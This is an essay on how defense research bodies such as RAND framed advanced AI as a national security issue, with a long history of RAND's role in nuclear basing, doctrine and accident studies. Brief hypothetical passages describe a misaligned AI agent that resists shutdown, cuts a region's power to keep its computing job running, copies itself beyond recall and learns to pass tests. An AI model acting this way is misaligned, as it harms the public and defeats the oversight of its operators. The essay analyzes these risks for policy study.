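# How Defense Research Institutions Shaped the View of Advanced AI as a National Security Issue

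## What is a defense research institution, and what is a security frame?

Defense research institutions are research bodies outside the armed forces that study defense questions, often with government money. The United States set up many of them during and after the Second World War. The best known, the RAND Corporation, made its name advising the Air Force on nuclear weapons and now has a center that studies advanced AI. Other defense research institutions have also taken up the subject. Their analysts write about spies who might steal a leading AI model, terrorists who might use one to make a pathogen, and competition with China. They also write about AI systems that might do great harm with no enemy involved, though people disagree about how well they have handled that subject. Analysts who have spent their careers studying enemies may look for an enemy first, but governments listen to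 them, and a neglected problem may need that attention.

### Who pays, and who picks the questions

These organizations get their money from quite different sources. Many are federally funded research and development centers, a legal category for bodies that contractors run for government agencies under long-term agreements. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress, counts 41 such centers, ten of them under the Department of Defense. Purchasing rules give a center access to sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, the center must be objective and independent, stay free of conflicts of interest, and not use its access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Contracts run for up to five years and can be renewed more or less indefinitely, and one laboratory has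 worked under the same contract since 1964.

RAND, a private nonprofit, operates four of these centers, one each for the Air Force, the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026). The Air Force chooses the research questions at its center, Project AIR FORCE. RAND's *Work with Us* says that the Air Force's studies office collects proposed topics each January, a steering group under the vice chiefs of the Air Force and Space Force approves the plan in June, and projects start in October. Generals and senior civilians can pay for extra studies during the year. At other defense centers too, a Defense Department sponsor must approve all work before it goes on contract, as Gallo notes. The rules on independence therefore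 protect a center's findings more than its choice of topics, and Project AIR FORCE has little way to use Air Force money to study a question that no senior Air Force leader wants to ask.

RAND also uses donations and a modest endowment to pay for projects it describes as too new or too urgent for its usual clients. Much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology is, in RAND's words, "independently initiated and supported by donors." The same RAND logo can therefore appear on a report about air bases whose topic Air Force officers approved and on a report about AI that a philanthropist paid for.

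The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that opened in 2007, doesn't run a federal center. It raises money from foundations, companies (some of them arms makers) and governments. Its staff keep editorial control, but they can only do work that someone will fund. Other institutions are based at universities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University started in 2019, mainly on philanthropic grants, and its researchers choose their topics within the scope of those grants. One early topic was AI failures that happen without an attacker. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned that fragile machine learning systems could fail unpredictably inside power plants, hospitals and weapons. CSET differs from the 15 "university affiliated research centers", which the Defense Department sponsors directly on terms close to those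 of the federal centers.

Government laboratories build and test things as well as giving advice. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, is legally a federally funded center, like RAND's four, because the Department of Energy sponsors it and a private company operates it. The department sets its main mission. In fiscal year 2025, Livermore spent $2.14 billion of federal research money, including $1.70 billion from the Energy Department and $388 million from Defense, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. RAND's four centers together spent about $236 million. Because studies cost far less than hardware, an institution's budget is a poor guide to how much it influenced government thinking.

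### How a problem becomes a security problem

A security frame presents a problem as a threat to the nation. It influences who handles the problem and which remedies look reasonable. The standard theory of how problems acquire this status comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is an utterance that performs an action, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Wæver argued that an official who calls a development a matter of "security" claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

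Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security* (1998), made this into a method for telling securitization apart from ordinary politics. A speaker declares that something valuable, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence. If an audience accepts the claim, exceptional measures that it would otherwise have resisted, such as secrecy or emergency powers, become legitimate. If the audience does not accept it, the speaker has only attempted securitization. An attempt can succeed or fail whether or not the threat is real.

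The theory's weak point is its account of the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) collects complaints that the 1998 book never explained who counts as the audience or how an observer would recognize acceptance. It cites a study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, in which Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but won the formal vote in Parliament, which was enough. Similarly, a think tank that presents AI as a security issue may need to persuade only a committee chair, an agency head or one company's security team.

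Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!" Its background was Cold War Eastern Europe, where ruling parties could shut down argument about almost any unwelcome change by labeling it a threat to the state. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, quotes the 1998 book's view that returning issues to normal bargaining is the preferred "long-range option." Normal bargaining still includes laws, budgets and public decisions, but not the claim that survival is at stake and the usual rules must give way.

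In discussing the environment, Wæver gives more specific reasons against using the security label, several of them from other scholars. The security field developed around conflicts in which one state tries to force its will on another, whereas most environmental damage is unintended. The label also invites centralized responses from military and intelligence bodies, which suit an invasion better than pollution. And it encourages people to blame other countries and overlook their own contribution. This last warning applies fairly easily to AI, since a government that thinks of dangerous AI as Chinese AI may examine models from California less closely. The case for the label is that it mobilizes people. Buzan, whom Wæver quotes, granted that it signals danger and sets priority, and expected it to persist for that reason.

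A security frame can be present without the full sequence of threat, acceptance and exceptional measures, and AI policy may be an example. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which words appear near one another in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, the nearest words to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability", which are engineering terms. In the Chinese texts, the nearest word to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability". Guo and Zhang assume that governments have securitized AI, but their American result looks more like routine risk management. Word patterns cannot show, however, which agency got the money or the powers.

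### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) helps identify which dangers a security frame would pick out. It starts from the distinction most analysts were using, between misuse and accident. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with faked video or a drone used as a bomb. Accident means that the system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, either the culprit or the malfunction.

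They added a third, structure, which covers how a technology changes the incentives around it and how those incentives shape decisions about the technology. Their example is the European railway system before 1914. Interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilization. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped bring on a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

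The categories overlap, since pressure from rivals and superiors can help cause an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive.

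Each category of risk calls for different remedies and experts. Analysts of misuse propose limits on access and publication, and borrow from biotechnology, where the same research can be used to heal or kill. Those who study accidents turn to machine learning engineers, who try to make systems more robust and their reasoning easier to inspect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted historians and social scientists to work on structural risk, and countries to agree on shared rules.

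Misalignment, meaning an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend, falls under accident in this scheme. The fit is awkward because "accident" suggests a breakdown, while a misaligned system may work very well toward the wrong end and keep at it when people try to stop it. Krueger, in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), objected for a different reason. He argued that calling a disaster an accident is too lenient on a developer who knowingly took a reckless gamble, even if the developer did not intend the disaster. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah seems right about the word, but Krueger's worry about negligence still stands, since looking for malice or for bugs would not reveal negligence.

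Loss of control, which is separate from misalignment, means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. If operators switch off a misaligned model within a minute, alignment has failed but they still have control. People can also lose control of an AI that does exactly what it was asked to do, for example if a criminal releases an agent to copy itself across the internet and nobody can recall it.

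Wæver's point about wills is also hard to apply to misalignment. Pollution has no will, and a misaligned model has no hostile person behind it, but the model may plan, adapt and resist, so a defense planner could easily come to treat it as another adversary.

### An AI agent disables a power grid

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, cuts off a region's electricity in January. The government's response will depend on what it believes caused the outage, even though the houses go cold just as fast whatever the cause.

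| Cause | Type of risk | Who would probably lead | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state directs the agent | Misuse | White House security staff, intelligence agencies, the military | Identify the state; retaliate, threaten or impose sanctions; harden the grid |
| A criminal directs it for ransom | Misuse | The FBI and prosecutors | Arrests, seizure of funds, tighter access to the model |
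| A design error: the agent misreads sensor data and trips the breakers | Accident | The utility, its supplier and electricity regulators | Repair, better testing, backup controls, damages |
| The model's own unintended aim: told to keep a computing job running, it cuts off homes to secure the power | Accident, as misalignment | No obvious agency; the developer knows most | Stop every copy, find out how training produced the aim, retrain, limit what such models may operate |

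The first two cases involve somebody to threaten or arrest, so the usual methods of deterrence and policing apply. With the design error, there is nobody to deter, but engineers can find the fault, and a good repair should hold. The unintended aim is harder to deal with because threats have no obvious target and restoring the power leaves the aim in place, perhaps in thousands of copies of the same model doing other jobs. Even if the model later passes a test, it may only have learned to recognize tests.

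All four cases might look like an intrusion in the first hours. If officials assume a foreign attack when the model acted alone, they may retaliate against a state that did nothing. If they blame the model for what was a foreign attack, the attacker is free to try again. Any case in the table may also have a structural cause. For example, the utility may have given an agent control of its breakers because its competitors had done so, and it may have cut the staff who could have run the grid by hand.

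Manual controls help against both a spy and a faulty model, as does denying AI agents permission to shut down a region, so a security frame does little harm when these are the remedies. It can do considerable harm when the two problems need different remedies, because spending money on tracing foreign hackers doesn't help researchers explain how training gave a model the wrong aim.

### Tests for influence and for crowding out

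A policy's resemblance to something an analyst wrote earlier is weak evidence that the analyst's work shaped it, yet both critics and admirers of defense research institutions often credit them with great influence on that basis. Suppose a RAND study recommends that AI companies guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a year later a government rule requires it. Officials may have taken the idea from the study, or they and RAND may both have taken it from a third party. The agency may also have already wanted the rule and commissioned the study to support it, which is a realistic possibility wherever sponsors approve the topics.

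Influence therefore requires a change in a decision that can be traced to the study, for example through a dated draft that includes the study's proposal or testimony from the person who decided. There must also be some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different. Scholars of securitization face a similar problem. Balzacq and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat a change of policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a threat, but object that policies change by degrees. The strict test will miss some real influence, especially influence that spreads slowly through vocabulary and careers and leaves few documents.

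Crowding out happens when one problem loses attention, money or authority because another takes its place. Wæver reports Elizabeth Ferris's finding that notions of security threat were crowding out the older European view of immigration as a humanitarian or economic matter. That is a loss of attention, but the finding doesn't show whether any budget or agency shrank.

Judging whether a security frame crowds out other work on AI risk requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the frame. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government raises its spending on AI-enabled cyberattacks from $10 million to $100 million and its spending on misalignment from $5 million to $8 million. Misalignment's share falls from a third to about 7 percent, but that doesn't show whether the frame helped or hurt. If no one in government would have taken up misalignment without the alarm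 about cyberattacks, spending on it would have stayed at $5 million, and the frame added $3 million. If officials had planned to spend $20 million on misalignment and moved the difference to cyber defense, the frame reduced that spending by $12 million. Authority is harder to divide than money, because usually only one agency can lead the response to a crisis.

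## How much did RAND shape American nuclear doctrine?

People who credit defense research institutions with great influence usually have nuclear strategy in mind. Enough documents are now public to check the claim. RAND's influence differed across three things often called "doctrine": where the Air Force kept its bombers, what officials announced about how they would fight, and which targets the war plans assigned.

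### From submarine hunting to systems analysis

RAND grew out of the operational research of the Second World War, in which scientists used combat records to improve tactics. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* gives an example from Britain's air campaign against German submarines. Aircrews set their depth charges to explode 100 feet down because they assumed a submarine would see the aircraft two minutes ahead and dive that far. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues found that this was true on average but did not help, because pilots could not tell where a submarine at that depth was. The submarines they could still locate had noticed the aircraft late and reached only about 25 feet. After crews reset the charges to 25 feet, the attacks did so much more damage that captured German sailors thought the British had a new explosive.

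General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the Army Air Forces, feared that such scientists would return to universities and industry when the war ended. In the autumn of 1945 he met executives of the Douglas Aircraft Company at an airfield near San Francisco and pledged $10 million of leftover research money for a group of civilian scientists at Douglas, enough to support them for a few years without pressure for early results. The arrangement with Douglas did not work out, and RAND became an independent nonprofit in May 1948, with the Air Force still its main client. No other service had the atomic bomb at the time, so advising the Air Force came close to advising the government on nuclear war.

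Unlike Blackett, RAND's researchers had no combat records to study, because nobody had fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides. They developed systems analysis, which compares whole combinations of weapons, bases, supplies and tactics, many of which do not exist yet. The analyst estimates how much it would cost to reach a fixed goal with each combination, or how much each would achieve on a fixed budget. A good analyst also asks whether the client has chosen the right goal.

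### The bomber-basing study

In May 1951 Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, passed on a question from the Air Force to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician he had recently hired part-time. The Air Force wanted to know how the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the nuclear bombers, should base itself overseas. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection of his and his wife Roberta's writings, reports that Wohlstetter first took this for a routine logistics problem and changed his mind over a weekend.

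SAC's main bomber, the B-47, could strike targets about 1,750 nautical miles from its base without refueling. Soviet targets lay 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the United States. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s on about 30 American bases in peacetime and to fly them to about 70 bases abroad when war began. Congress favored the plan and had voted $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad in fiscal year 1952 alone.

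As a logistics problem, the job was to get bombers within range at a tolerable price. Wohlstetter, the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz saw that a base close enough for bombing the Soviet Union was also close enough for Soviet aircraft to bomb, and the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb in 1949. So they asked instead which bases would let the Strategic Air Command (SAC) destroy its targets while under Soviet attack. They gave their full answer in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), a report usually known by its number, R-266.

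They began by splitting a base's location into four distances: to the target, to the best entry point through Soviet defenses, to the source of supplies, and to the airfields from which the Soviets could attack. A base near the Soviet border is close to targets and entry points but easier for the Soviets to attack.

They then calculated how the cost of a bomber force rose with distance. Tankers could extend a B-47's reach, but a force able to strike at 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as one striking at 1,750, and at 5,200 it cost ten times as much. Landing to refuel at an overseas base was far cheaper, adding about 15 percent to the three-year cost of buying and operating a wing of B-47s in the United States. Operating a wing from a main base overseas added more than 50 percent to its peacetime cost.

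Next they estimated that a single mass strike with 120 Soviet atomic bombs could knock out 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on American bases. If crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss fell below 20 percent. Most bases abroad could not count on that much warning, because five-sixths of them lay within 100 miles of the sea and radar coverage over the ocean was poor.

Finally, the team worked through whole campaigns on paper. They compared the cost of destroying the same Soviet industrial targets from each base system, counting the cost of its tankers, its defenses and the bombers it would lose on the ground and in the air.

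| Wartime base system | Cost of reaching targets | Exposure on the ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating bases overseas, near the Soviet Union | Low | High, under repeated attack | Middling against 30 Soviet bombs; as costly as air refueling against 120 |
| Operating bases overseas, farther back | High | Nearly as high | Worst of the four |
| Bases in the United States, refueling in the air | Very high | Low, given warning | Safe but very expensive |
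| Bases in the United States, refueling on the ground overseas | Moderate | Low; two to three hours at a stop near Soviet territory | Cheapest, and little affected by the number of Soviet bombs |

More radar, more interceptors and blast protection at the overseas bases would have raised the cost of each bomber the Air Force bought by 30 percent but cut the cost of each bomber that survived an attack by 35 percent. On a fixed budget, that meant about 23 percent fewer bombers before the attack and about 54 percent more after it. The team still preferred refueling stops, because the Soviets could cancel this gain by building more bombs. Having the bombers elsewhere during an attack worked almost as well against a large Soviet stockpile as against a small one, and nobody in Washington knew which the Soviets would have in 1956.

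When a number was doubtful, Wohlstetter also usually chose the value that favored the plan he was arguing against. This made his conclusions hard to dismiss, because if the plan still lost, critics could not blame the doubtful number.

### What the Air Force did with the advice

RAND issued a summary of the study in March 1953 and briefed it throughout the Air Staff (the Air Force's headquarters in Washington) and at several commands. The Air Staff wrote its own analysis that September. In April 1954, Wohlstetter and colleagues reported that the Air Force appeared to be planning for some medium-bomber wings to fly from the United States and refuel abroad. Rowen, in a commentary for Zarate and Sokolski, wrote that the Air Force had accepted the recommendation and begun to carry it out by the end of 1955. Rowen had an interest in saying so because he co-wrote the study, but the 1954 report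 recorded the change while it was under way.

The Air Force was slower to protect the bombers at home. The team had proposed an automatic trigger for evacuating them and skeleton crews on hand at all times at bases with poor warning. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) still found that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent a sizable American response. The radar network had large gaps, and the bombers took too long to leave. The report recommended about fifty measures, which would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense.

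Their earlier advice was also going out of date. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) had warned that existing defenses, including those RAND recommended, would be "entirely ineffective" against a long-range missile that arrived with essentially no warning.

### Second-strike capability

In R-266, bomber survival mattered because losing bombers made a bombing campaign more expensive. By 1956, RAND's analysts had made survival the test of deterrence. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb an enemy's first strike, the attack that opens a nuclear war, and still do enough damage in return that the enemy would regret having started. Wohlstetter later insisted that his team developed this theory through the basing work rather than starting with it.

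According to the theory, deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, so officials should count those instead of the total. The two numbers may have little to do with each other. To use invented figures, if a tenth of a force of 2,000 bombers survives, 200 are left to retaliate, while if half of a force of 800 survives, 400 are left. RAND therefore called matching the Soviets plane for plane "irrelevant" to deterrence in the strict sense. A large, unprotected force might even be dangerous, since the Soviets could win by striking first but not otherwise.

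The idea of nuclear deterrence came from outside RAND. Bernard Brodie, then at Yale, argued in 1946 that nuclear weapons were mainly useful as a threat. RAND worked out what that threat required in practice. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) took this argument to the public, first as a RAND paper and then as an article in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. It disputed the belief, held by many commentators at the time, that neither side would dare attack once both had hydrogen bombs, and that this balance would last without further effort.

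Wohlstetter answered with a list of hurdles, all of which a force must clear to retaliate. It has to operate safely in peacetime at a cost the country can bear, and it has to survive the attack. Leaders must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The surviving bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory, penetrate its defenses, and destroy their targets despite shelters and other civil defense.

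Wohlstetter compared two countries with powerful but unprotected forces to gunfighters in a Western who can each hope to survive only by shooting first. If both sides can retaliate, each has less reason to rush to attack. He added that quicker reactions could raise the risk of accidental war, and that deterring an all-out attack would do little to stop small ones.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted by Zarate and Sokolski, called the article "probably the single most important" in the history of American strategic thought. His judgment concerns ideas, and the weapons that solved the survival problem had several sources. Rowen credits Wohlstetter's circle with part of the solution for land-based missiles. Most engineers believed a shelter could withstand a blast pressure of only 30 to 40 pounds per square inch. Paul Weidlinger, a structural engineer Wohlstetter had recruited to work on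 the problem, designed structures about ten times as strong, and later versions were stronger still. The Air Force put its small Minuteman missiles in underground silos of this kind. But the force that was hardest to destroy, the Polaris missile submarines that began patrols in 1960, came from the Navy's own program.

### Counterforce goes to the Pentagon

In January 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that the United States would rely on "massive retaliatory power" to deter aggression. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), a thesis on the strategist William Kaufmann, describes the reply Kaufmann published later that year, before he joined RAND. Kaufmann argued that a threat deters only if the enemy believes that the United States can carry it out, that the damage would exceed the gain, and that the United States really would act. The Soviets had good reason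 to doubt the last condition, since the United States had fought the Korean War without using nuclear weapons. Kaufmann wanted stronger conventional forces.

At RAND, Kaufmann worked on another answer, called counterforce. In a nuclear war, the United States would first attack Soviet bombers, missiles and other military forces, not cities. It would hold back a protected reserve that could destroy the cities later, giving Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities. The plan needed a second-strike force, because the reserve could deter only if it could survive a Soviet attack. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) also asked whether a threat to cities alone, with perhaps ten million Russian dead, was enough to deter a general war.

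The journalist Fred Kaplan, in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), traces part of the Air Force's interest in RAND's ideas to its rivalry with the Navy. The Navy's early Polaris missiles were not accurate enough to hit much besides cities, so a strategy of hitting military targets favored the Air Force's bombers and missiles.

In 1961 President Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, brought a group of RAND people into the Pentagon or hired them as consultants. Others followed.

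| Person | Work at RAND | Later government role |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Hitch | Head of economics | Pentagon comptroller from 1961, in charge of the defense budget |
| Alain Enthoven | Economist, strategic forces | Hitch's deputy; from 1965, assistant secretary for systems analysis |
| Henry Rowen | Co-author of R-266 | Deputy assistant secretary for international security affairs from 1961 |
| William Kaufmann | Counterforce | Consultant and speechwriter to defense secretaries from 1961 |
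| Daniel Ellsberg | Command and control of nuclear forces | Consultant on war-plan guidance in 1961; Pentagon staff from 1964 |
| Andrew Marshall | Strategic forces, from 1949 | National Security Council in the early 1970s; head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 |

They already knew each other's work. Wohlstetter and Rowen thanked Hitch, Enthoven, Kaufmann and Marshall in the acknowledgments of their 1959 paper on military posture. Marshall stayed longest, and Schutte (2015) argues in *Casting Net Assessment* that he had formed most of his ideas by the time he entered government. Wohlstetter never took a policymaking post, though McNamara gave him the Defense Department's highest honor in 1965.

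Within weeks of taking office, McNamara heard Kaufmann's briefing on counterforce, a strategy Kaufmann had developed at RAND. In May 1962 he presented the strategy to NATO ministers behind closed doors in Athens, in an address that Kaufmann had drafted. On June 16 he gave a public version at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, telling graduates that in a nuclear war the main American aim should be to destroy the enemy's military forces, not its civilian population.

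The war plan changed too. SAC's headquarters in Omaha had led work on the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, finished in December 1960. It combined all the services' nuclear plans into one enormous attack on the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, with almost no way to hold part of it back. McNamara ordered a revision, and Ellsberg drafted guidance for it. The new plan, which took effect in mid-1962, separated Soviet nuclear forces from other military targets and from cities. In principle, a president could now order an attack that spared the cities, China or a country in Eastern Europe.

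### Three historians, three kinds of decision

Kaplan's book treats the RAND strategists as the people who taught the government how to think about the bomb, though, as Li notes, he faults them for relying on numbers where they had almost no data. Bruce Kuklick is more skeptical of their influence. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), he argues that officials mostly acted for political reasons and used the strategists' ideas to justify what they had done or meant to do. David Alan Rosenberg studied the war plans themselves, most fully in "The Origins of Overkill" (1983). He found that military planners, above all at SAC, drove the choice of targets, with only loose civilian control.

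The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because each has his best evidence on a different kind of decision.

Kaplan's view fits the basing case best. Kuklick's argument does not fit it well, because Wohlstetter's team told the Air Force to change a plan that its leaders and Congress supported and were already paying for. The timing is also consistent with Kaplan's view, since the briefings took place in 1953 and the plans changed in 1954.

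The Air Force would probably have pulled its bombers back at some point without RAND. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the growing Soviet stockpile was already forcing revisions. The Air Force planned to operate its heavy bombers from home and stage them through bases overseas, which resembled what the team wanted for the B-47s. Its own analysts were also studying the danger, and RAND cites a December 1954 Air Force report on whether the radar network could warn of a sneak attack on SAC. RAND seems to have sped up the change and steered the Air Force toward refueling on the ground and away from more expensive solutions.

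RAND had a very direct influence on the doctrine declared in 1962, because Kaufmann wrote the speech. Some change was coming anyway, since Kennedy had campaigned against relying on massive retaliation and General Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief of staff, had published a well-known case for more flexible forces. But the idea of sparing cities in a nuclear war probably would not have reached a public speech so soon without RAND.

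Kuklick is more persuasive about why officials wanted the idea and why they dropped it. McNamara also used the Ann Arbor speech to criticize small national nuclear forces, which was a message to France and other allies. The Air Force then cited counterforce in asking for more missiles and bombers, since every new Soviet missile site was a new target. By 1964 McNamara was emphasizing "assured destruction", which RAND alumni had also helped him develop. It measured the American force by its ability to destroy a set share of the Soviet population and industry even after a Soviet first strike. Enthoven, whom Zarate and Sokolski quote, later explained that this was a test of whether the deterrent was adequate, not a description of how the United States would use its weapons. The doctrine also seemed to limit the size of the force, which helped McNamara refuse requests for more weapons.

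RAND had the least effect on war plans, where Rosenberg's account is the most convincing. By 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already sorted targets into three groups: Soviet nuclear forces, industry, and armies advancing on Europe. R-266 contains the military's code names for the first two, "Bravo" and "Delta". Wohlstetter's team took these categories from the planners and tested most of its campaigns against a single list of industrial targets. Aiming at Soviet bombers was therefore an old military idea, to which Kaufmann added the idea of holding back from attacks on cities.

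That restraint was the hardest part to get into the plan. The American stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons in 1953 to about 18,000 in 1960. Rosenberg shows that planners found targets for the new weapons as intelligence lists grew and as the planners demanded near-certain destruction of each target. The 1962 revision gave presidents options on paper, but many military targets were close to cities, and planners in Omaha still worked out the details. A decade later, the Nixon administration found that even the smaller options involved very large attacks. In 1974 James Schlesinger, a later secretary of defense who had worked at RAND, announced a new effort to create limited options.

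### How the influence worked

RAND had its clearest effect when its researchers changed the question. They could do so partly because Arnold's money had given them time and partly because, by RAND's later account, the Air Force gave them wide access to information on operations, technology, intelligence and plans. An outsider could have worried about a Soviet attack on the bases, but would have struggled to show what each alternative would cost. RAND's analysts told the Air Force that its bombers were in the wrong places, but in these reports they did not consider whether it had too many. RAND said plainly in 1956 that its study had nothing to contribute on whether the country needed more or fewer B-52s.

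RAND also supplied the method of systems analysis. Hitch used it to rebuild the defense budget around purposes, such as strategic retaliation, so that officials could compare a Navy missile with an Air Force bomber that did the same job. In 1965 President Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the same budgeting system, but most had given it up by the early 1970s. It lasted at the Pentagon, where it gave civilians with no command experience a way to question generals and admirals. The weakness of systems analysis, which Kaplan identified, was that nobody could check an estimate of how many bombers would survive a nuclear attack, whereas Blackett could check his arithmetic against the next month's submarine sinkings.

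RAND also influenced doctrine through its people. Kaufmann attacked massive retaliation in print in 1954, but Dulles kept the policy. Seven years later Kaufmann was writing for the secretary of defense, and some of the same thinking became official within eighteen months. A new president with different views explains part of the difference, but someone still had to have the alternative ready and be in a position to write it into policy. Li argues that Kaufmann never fully believed in the nuclear exchanges he helped plan and would rather have spent the money on conventional forces. If so, even a strategist who wrote a secretary's speeches could get only part of what he wanted.

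Officials and officers who never read a RAND report picked up its vocabulary, including "first strike" and "second strike", which analysts now try to apply to advanced AI. RAND could not control how people used these terms. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine under Wohlstetter's title, agreed that deterrence depends on what would be left after an attack and concluded that American strength must therefore be "overwhelming — not marginal." Wohlstetter's colleagues had used the same argument to show that a bigger force could not substitute for a protected one.

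## Did nuclear strategists attend to accidents as well as enemies?

Strategists and weapons engineers were studying nuclear accidents by the mid-1950s, years before the crashes that made the subject famous. RAND proposed remedies in 1958, and the military quickly adopted some of them. But the government acted much faster to prevent people from misusing a weapon than to prevent fires and crashes from setting one off. The reasons for this difference help show whether a defense institution can handle a danger that no enemy causes.

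The risk of an accidental nuclear explosion grew because bomb designs changed. In early bombs, crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule until shortly before use, so a burning aircraft could not produce a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the military began to receive "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material permanently inside a shell of high explosive. These suited a bomber force that had to leave at short notice, but they made switches and circuits the main barrier between an accident and a nuclear blast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still called the risk a "negligible factor", and in August 1958 a briefer assured President Eisenhower that it "approaches zero", according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

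Officials had already tried to decide how much risk was tolerable. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* describes a study that began by assuming accidental detonations could acceptably kill about as many Americans a year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did. *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons accidents, gives the resulting limits as a yearly chance of accidental detonation of 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb.

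### Iklé and the arithmetic of rare events

RAND's main contribution came from the sociologist Fred Iklé, working with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky. Their 1958 report, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, argued that it was little reassurance that no weapon had yet gone off by accident. A few years without an accident reveal little about a future with more weapons and more flights, yet anyone who estimated the probability by counting past accidents would get zero.

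Madansky used Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives. A simple example with invented figures shows why the number of future opportunities for an accident matters. Suppose the analyst initially treats every accident probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* safe handlings of a weapon, the chance that the next *m* will all be safe is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). With 10,000 safe handlings in the past and 10,000 to come, the chance is about one half. With 90,000 to come, it is about one in ten. This starting belief is far too pessimistic, because it implies an even chance that a weapon will explode the first time a crew moves it, which nobody believed. A more optimistic one gives a lower risk, but that risk is still above zero and still rises with the number of future handlings.

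The team also considered deliberate acts by Americans, including servicemen with mental illnesses. Iklé wanted two people in charge of each critical control, coded locks on the weapons, and sensors that would keep a warhead from detonating unless it had moved as it would in a real attack.

Iklé (2005), in *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima*, recalled briefing the Pentagon, after which General Curtis LeMay ordered action on every recommendation. Other records support part of his account. By February 1959 General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at SAC, was citing a "Two-Man Policy" as one reason an accidental detonation was very unlikely. The sensors also came quickly. The first ones for warheads date to 1958, and existing weapons were fitted with them in 1959–61, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a former safety manager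 at Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. Sandia's engineers may have had the idea without RAND's help. According to the National Security Archive (2022), they called the sensors "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. Iklé's memory seems too generous about the locks, which the military fought for years.

Strategists who studied nuclear accidents also had enemies in mind. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* covered both a true accident and an enemy setting off a weapon so that it looked like an American accident.

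### Goldsboro

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. The aircraft was on airborne alert, SAC's practice of keeping some armed bombers in the air so that a Soviet surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. This practice addressed a weakness that RAND's basing studies had stressed, but it also meant flying hydrogen bombs over American farmland.

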